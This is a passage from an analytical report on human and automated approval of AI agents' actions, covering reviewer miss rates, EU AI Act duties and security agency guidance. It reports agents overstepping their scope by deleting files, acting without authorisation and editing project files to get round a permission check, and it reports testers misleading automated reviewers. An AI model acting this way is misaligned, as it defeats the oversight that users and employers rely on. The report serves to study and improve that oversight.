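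Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the reviewing model, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Better information helped the model, as it had helped Hossain's volunteers. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything it expects from its agent unprompted.

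OpenAI's version has similar strengths. In the snapshot Trębacz and colleagues describe, the software approved 713 of the 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In synthetic tests, the software refused 90.3% of overreaching actions.

A harder test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks for Claude Code in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or acceptable risk was not, and 81.0% of the harmful actions went ahead. One reason is that automated review doesn't check edits to files inside the project, and the agent sometimes edited a file to do what it would normally have done with a command. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewing model was no better than chance at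 telling harmful actions from acceptable ones, stopping only 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, and Anthropic has since changed the software, so 81.0% isn't an estimate for everyday work. The result does show that automated review is weakest when an instruction leaves unclear what the agent may do and the reviewing model has to guess what the user meant.

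### How a filter changes the odds

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 requests, of which one is harmful. Software passes 1% of the routine requests and 89% of the harmful ones to the employee, and lets the rest run. On average the employee sees

1,999 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.89 ≈ 20.9

prompts, and the chance that any one of them is harmful is 0.89 / 20.9, or about 1 in 23. Without the filter it was 1 in 2,000. At 50 requests a day, the employee would see roughly one prompt every two working days.

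The first and third rows of the table use an assumed 15 seconds per prompt. The fourth uses the catch rate and reading time for the outcome-based prompt in Hossain's experiment.

| Arrangement | Prompts to read | Reading time | Chance of stopping the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee reads everything and catches 50% | 2,000 | 8.3 hours | 50% |
| Employee catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 2,000 | Varies | 13.6% |
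| Filter, then an employee who catches 50% | 21 | 5 minutes | 45% |
| Filter, then a detailed prompt with a 75.8% catch rate | 21 | 12 minutes | 67% |
| Filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | None | 89% |

With a filter, an equally careful employee stops slightly fewer harmful actions than someone who reads everything, because 11% of the harmful actions never reach them, but the reading takes five minutes instead of a full working day. That leaves time for better prompts. A 33-second prompt is unrealistic for 2,000 requests but easy to justify for 21. The 75.8% is probably optimistic, though, because half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, while harmful requests are still fairly rare here, at 1 in 23.

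The last row looks best, but it includes about 20 needless blocks. Products that block first and let the agent look for another way, as Claude Code does, can handle many of these without involving anyone. If the product shows the blocked action to the employee and lets them override it, protection drops towards the level of the third and fourth rows. A person's approval adds protection only where the software would otherwise let the action run.

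All this depends on how well the filter works. At the rates Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, the employee would see about 638 prompts, and each would be no more likely to be harmful than a prompt shown without the filter.

### The case for keeping people involved

Companies that sell agents benefit when the agents stop less often, and so do their customers. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automated review produced about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes ready for a colleague to check. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But teams that choose automated review may already be more productive, and neither figure measures harm. A company with this incentive could easily set its automated reviewer to approve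 too much, and its customers would have trouble noticing. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often leave people to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

Wang and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that even a capable reviewing model can't recover what the user never wrote down, and that an attacker who can mislead one language model may be able to mislead the second. Evidence supports both points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history of the code. At OpenAI, testers misled the automated reviewer into approving commands.

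When Wang and colleagues surveyed products in April 2026, they found none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That has changed quickly, but the argument about missing information still holds. It is a reason to send people the requests that their instructions don't settle, as well as those that look dangerous. Hossain and colleagues propose that software should block clear violations and pass "unknown" cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing, so that the person can add something the software lacks.

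People may also be poor at catching what the filter misses. Anthropic's testers refused very few of the dangerous commands that its software had allowed. An action that a model classifies as authorised will often seem authorised to a tired employee too. This weakens the case for having an average reviewer check what the filter allows, though a careful expert who knows the system might do better.

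Finally, employees may get worse at reviewing. An employee who sees one prompt every two days gets little practice, and would face a harmful one only about every nine weeks. They may also have lost track of what the agent has been doing for the past three hours. But rarer prompts give employees more time to recover from habituation, and a prompt that restates the original instruction can restore some of the lost context. No experiment has yet measured the net effect over months of work with agents.

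Seeded prompts are more useful when employees see fewer prompts. One seeded prompt among 2,000 hardly changes the share that look harmful, but one among 21 raises it from about 1 in 23 to 1 in 12 and gives the employee practice that would otherwise be hard to get.

### What employees still need to learn

When prompts are rare, the employee's first instruction matters more, because software uses it to judge everything that follows. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless task requires. It found, for example, that three of four products deleted an old settings file they should have left alone. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that Claude Code never overstepped when the instruction said what was in scope, but did so 17.1% of the time when it didn't. Employees can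 learn to write "delete only the branches on my machine" instead of "clean up old branches". This takes a few seconds and helps both the agent and the reviewing model, although an agent can still lose or ignore the limit.

Employees also have to decide when to turn full prompts back on. Anthropic recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says automated review is no replacement for this. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set his agent so that automated review can't approve messages to other people. A course could teach either rule in a few minutes, and they have to remember it once per task instead of at every prompt.

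Employees need a new habit for the prompts that remain. If software has already approved nearly everything routine, a prompt is a sign that something about the request was unclear or risky. The employee should reread their own instruction and find out why the action was stopped before allowing it. Anthropic's software won't approve actions in its most serious category at all, which includes sending confidential data outside the company. The employee can still run the command personally or switch to another mode, so someone who treats the block as a technical fault can get past it in seconds.

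## What must employers do, and who answers for a careless approval?

When an employee approves an agent's action and it does harm, the employer may have to show that it had prepared the employee properly. European Union law covers this preparation in some detail, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame for a single approval between the employee and others. The security agencies that recommend human approval mostly tell organisations to assign responsibility in advance.

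### The duty to train staff

The EU's AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them for work. A company whose staff use Cowork or Claude Code is normally a deployer. Article 4 of the Act requires both to address "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the duty applies to organisations of any size and extends to contractors who use AI on their behalf.

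The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty from 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks up the changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and under a new sentence they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They still have to consider what their staff already know and how they will use the system.

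The old wording was about results, though only as far as the company could achieve them, while the new wording is about effort. Suppose an employer gives everyone a course on agents and then finds that they still catch 14% of harmful requests. A regulator could have asked under the old wording whether that was a sufficient level, but the employer can now reply that it took measures. Neither version requires a test or mentions approval prompts.

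The European Union's stated reason for the change is the burden on companies, especially small ones, not evidence about whether training works. But the evidence on short lessons suggests that no employer could honestly guarantee how well its staff would review an agent's requests.

Employers have a lot of freedom in how they comply. The Bundesnetzagentur says they don't need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer, and that measures can range from self-study to advanced training. Its suggested programme starts with basic terms and the history of AI, and covers the risks of the particular system only in the second stage. An employer would do better to teach those risks first to someone who is about to start approving an agent's actions.

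### Stricter rules for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

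Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, as the radiologists who missed rare cancers showed, but Article 14 also requires effective oversight. A provider whose approval prompt showed only a file name would have trouble meeting that requirement by adding a note about automation bias.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent and trained people must each verify it separately, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate checks matter because two reviewers who rely on each other can catch fewer errors than one working alone.

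Article 26 requires employers that deploy a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A course can supply only part of that. Employees have little real authority to refuse if their manager complains about every delay, and little support if they get 50 prompts a day with no time set aside to review them. Employers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would help anyone who later needs to reconstruct what the employee saw.

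None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

Many office and coding agents may never fall under the high-risk rules. Classification depends largely on what a system is for, and ordinary email, scheduling and programming don't obviously belong to any of the listed uses. A product's AI component can also become high-risk by performing a safety function, but under the regulation, systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not perform one.

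But an employer can bring an agent under the rules by changing its purpose. If a company turns a general office agent into a tool for screening job applicants, and this makes the system high-risk, the Act treats the company as its provider, and the company must meet the design requirements of Article 14. For everyday approval prompts, Article 4 is probably the only one of these three articles that matters.

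### What security agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published in May 2026 relies more directly on human approval. The agencies recommend approval for high-impact actions and advise organisations to classify actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. They single out requests to delete logs, which organisations should hold until a person has reviewed them. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

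The guidance's only line on training is "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy". It does not discuss reflexive approval, automation bias or how many requests a person can judge in a day. The agencies come closest when they warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and when they recommend testing whether an agent can get around human approval. But those tests cover the agent, which doesn't need to get around human approval if the reviewer approves everything.

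An organisation could therefore add an approval prompt to every risky action, as the agencies recommend, and still have no effective review. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, give them as little access as possible and make their actions reversible. If an employer did all of that, a careless approval would seldom matter much.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, followed with interim advice on 20 August in response to several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC distinguishes between people who approve actions beforehand ("in the loop"), people who watch and can intervene ("on the loop") and agents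 that run without human review. For riskier uses, it recommends both human oversight and software-enforced limits. It also suggests repeating important instructions during long tasks in case the agent loses them, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, treats the reviewer as a possible target. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announce its list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they describe "human-agent trust exploitation" as confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. They say early adopters have experienced all ten risks, but they name an example for only six, and this is not one of them. *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, a commentary by the security company Zealynx, lists repeated prompts that people come to approve by reflex among the main ways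 this risk arises.

The remedies in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* are less convincing. The company, which sells approval software for agents, recommends explicit human confirmation, tamper-proof logs, and prompts that make high-impact actions look different. Some experimental evidence supports the distinctive prompts. But if an attack works by persuading people to confirm an action, asking them to confirm it again may not help much.

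### When the incident report says "the user approved it"

Suppose a bookkeeper gets the request used in Hossain's experiment, to approve sending an auditor a file called report.csv that contains full invoices instead of summary totals. The bookkeeper approves, and the incident report later reads "The user approved the transfer at 16:42." That may be true, but it doesn't show what the bookkeeper knew or had time to check, which an investigator would need to find out.

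| Question | An answer that counts against the employee | An answer that counts against the employer or vendor |
|---|---|---|
| What did the prompt show? | Full invoices going to an outside address | A file name and the correct recipient |
| Could this person understand it? | It was a payment of a kind they handle daily | It was a command that only a programmer could read |
| How much time did they have? | A few prompts that day and no deadline | Fifty prompts and a deadline set by a manager |
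| Who chose the settings? | The employee broke company policy by allowing every command | The company kept the vendor's defaults |
| What would refusing have cost? | One click | A lost afternoon, or a complaint from a manager |

At the reading times in Hossain's experiment, fifty prompts a day would take 13 to 28 minutes, depending on their design. If an employer expects careful review but leaves no time for it, employees will have to skip some prompts or fall behind with their other work.

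Logs can make a person's approval look more important than it was. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that work together to approve payments and make a mistake. Each agent handles a small part of the task and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which part went wrong. If a person clicked "approve" at the end, that click may be the only clear entry with a name and a time, and an investigator in a hurry may look no further.

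A warning on the screen is weaker evidence that an employee was careless than it seems. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people perceive attacks by compromised agents, found that security warnings often increase users' trust in an agent because they make it look transparent, so an employee who saw a warning may have felt safer because of it.

How much an approval reveals about the employee depends on how well a careful person would have done. Suppose half of a company's employees read every prompt and the other half approve everything without reading, and both groups receive equally many harmful requests. If careful readers catch a share *c* of harmful requests, the chance that a mistaken approval came from a careful reader is

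(1 − *c*) / ((1 − *c*) + 1).

The table applies this formula to two of the prompts in Hossain's experiment and to a command such as "cargo build", which looks the same whether or not it is harmful.

| Prompt | Share of harmful requests a careful reader catches | Chance that a mistaken approval came from a careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Command that hides the problem | 0% | 50% |
| Conventional | 45.0% | 35% |
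| Arranged around the outcome | 75.8% | 19% |

With the command that hides the problem, an employer learns nothing from an approval about whether the employee was careful, because half of those who approve are careful readers, the same share as among all employees. With the conventional prompt, more than a third of the people blamed for carelessness would have read the request properly. The true share is probably higher, because harmful requests are much rarer at work than in the experiment. An employer that wants to hold people responsible for their approvals therefore has a reason to give them better prompts first.

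Counting each person's mistakes is misleading too, because some people use agents far more than others. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a careful employee who answers 60 conventional prompts a day receives about 7.5 harmful requests in a 250-day working year and approves about four of them. A colleague who approves 10 prompts a day without reading them approves about 1.25 harmful requests a year, so the careful employee would have about three times as many incidents on record.

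### Does blame make people more careful?

The case for holding employees responsible is that personal consequences would give them a stronger reason to read each prompt. The warning email copied to managers in the Swiss phishing experiment seemed to help, though the evidence was thin. Responsibility can also give an employee a good reason to refuse approval, since "I have to answer for this" is hard for an impatient colleague to argue with.

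Penalties for careless approval would have to be large to make employees read every prompt. In the earlier example, in which one request in 2,000 was harmful, reading prompts cost about $1,000 for each harmful action stopped. An employee who weighs only personal costs would therefore have to face a penalty of more than $1,000 for approving a harmful action, or more than $2,000 if half of the mistakes never come to light. If the prompt hides the problem, no penalty is large enough, because reading the prompt would not reveal it.

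The opposing view is that blaming employees lets the system's designers avoid responsibility. The vendor decides what the approval prompt shows and whether the action is reversible. The employer decides what the agent can access and how much other work the employee has. The employee controls only the original instruction, perhaps some settings, and the final click. If each incident ends with a reprimand for the person who clicked, the employer has less reason to pay for a better approval prompt, and the next employee will see the same bad one.

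Blame can also make incidents worse. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, but the first person to notice a problem will often be the employee who approved the action. An employee who expects punishment may spend an hour trying to fix the damage before telling anyone. Others may protect themselves by refusing anything unfamiliar, which raises the false refusal rate.

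Both views have some force, but they partly concern different kinds of responsibility. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, summarising official guidance from May 2026, tells organisations that a human remains accountable for an agent's actions and their consequences. That human need not be whoever clicked "approve". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. After an incident, a named owner can restrict the agent's access or demand a better prompt, while the bookkeeper can only try to be more careful.

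The most defensible approach seems to be to make an owner responsible for the arrangement and judge individual approvals separately. An employee who manually runs a command after the software has blocked it for sending confidential data outside the company has made a deliberate choice and can fairly be asked to explain it. Someone who ignored a clear prompt despite having plenty of time to read it can fairly be asked to explain that too. The bookkeeper did neither. Articles 4, 14 and 26 would not decide any of these cases, since they place duties on providers and deployers. Whether an employer may discipline someone will usually depend on the contract and national employment law.

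### What a training record proves

After an incident, an employer will probably present a record that the employee completed a course. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and recommends documenting the type of training, its content and length, and who took part. A company can use this record to show that it took measures under Article 4.

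The training record is much weaker evidence about the employee. It shows that someone attended a course, or at least clicked through it, on a certain date. It doesn't show that they could recognise this particular request as harmful, that the prompt gave them enough information or that they had time to read it. The doctors who followed a chatbot's deliberate errors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, so their records would have shown them as fully trained.

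A record can also be out of date. An employee who took a course in June 2026 may have learned that Claude Code prompts for approval before most actions, but by the autumn automated review had become the default. The Bundesnetzagentur advises employers to refresh training when systems change and to check regularly whether the training has met its goals. Results from seeded prompts would be better evidence of competence than attendance, though a handful of tests is too few to judge one person reliably.

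The training record may even count against the employer. If the course taught that people stop reading repeated prompts, the employer knew this when it decided how many prompts to send and what other safeguards to use against harmful actions. It would have to explain why, after warning the bookkeeper about automation bias, it made a click on "report.csv" the only check between the invoices and the auditor.
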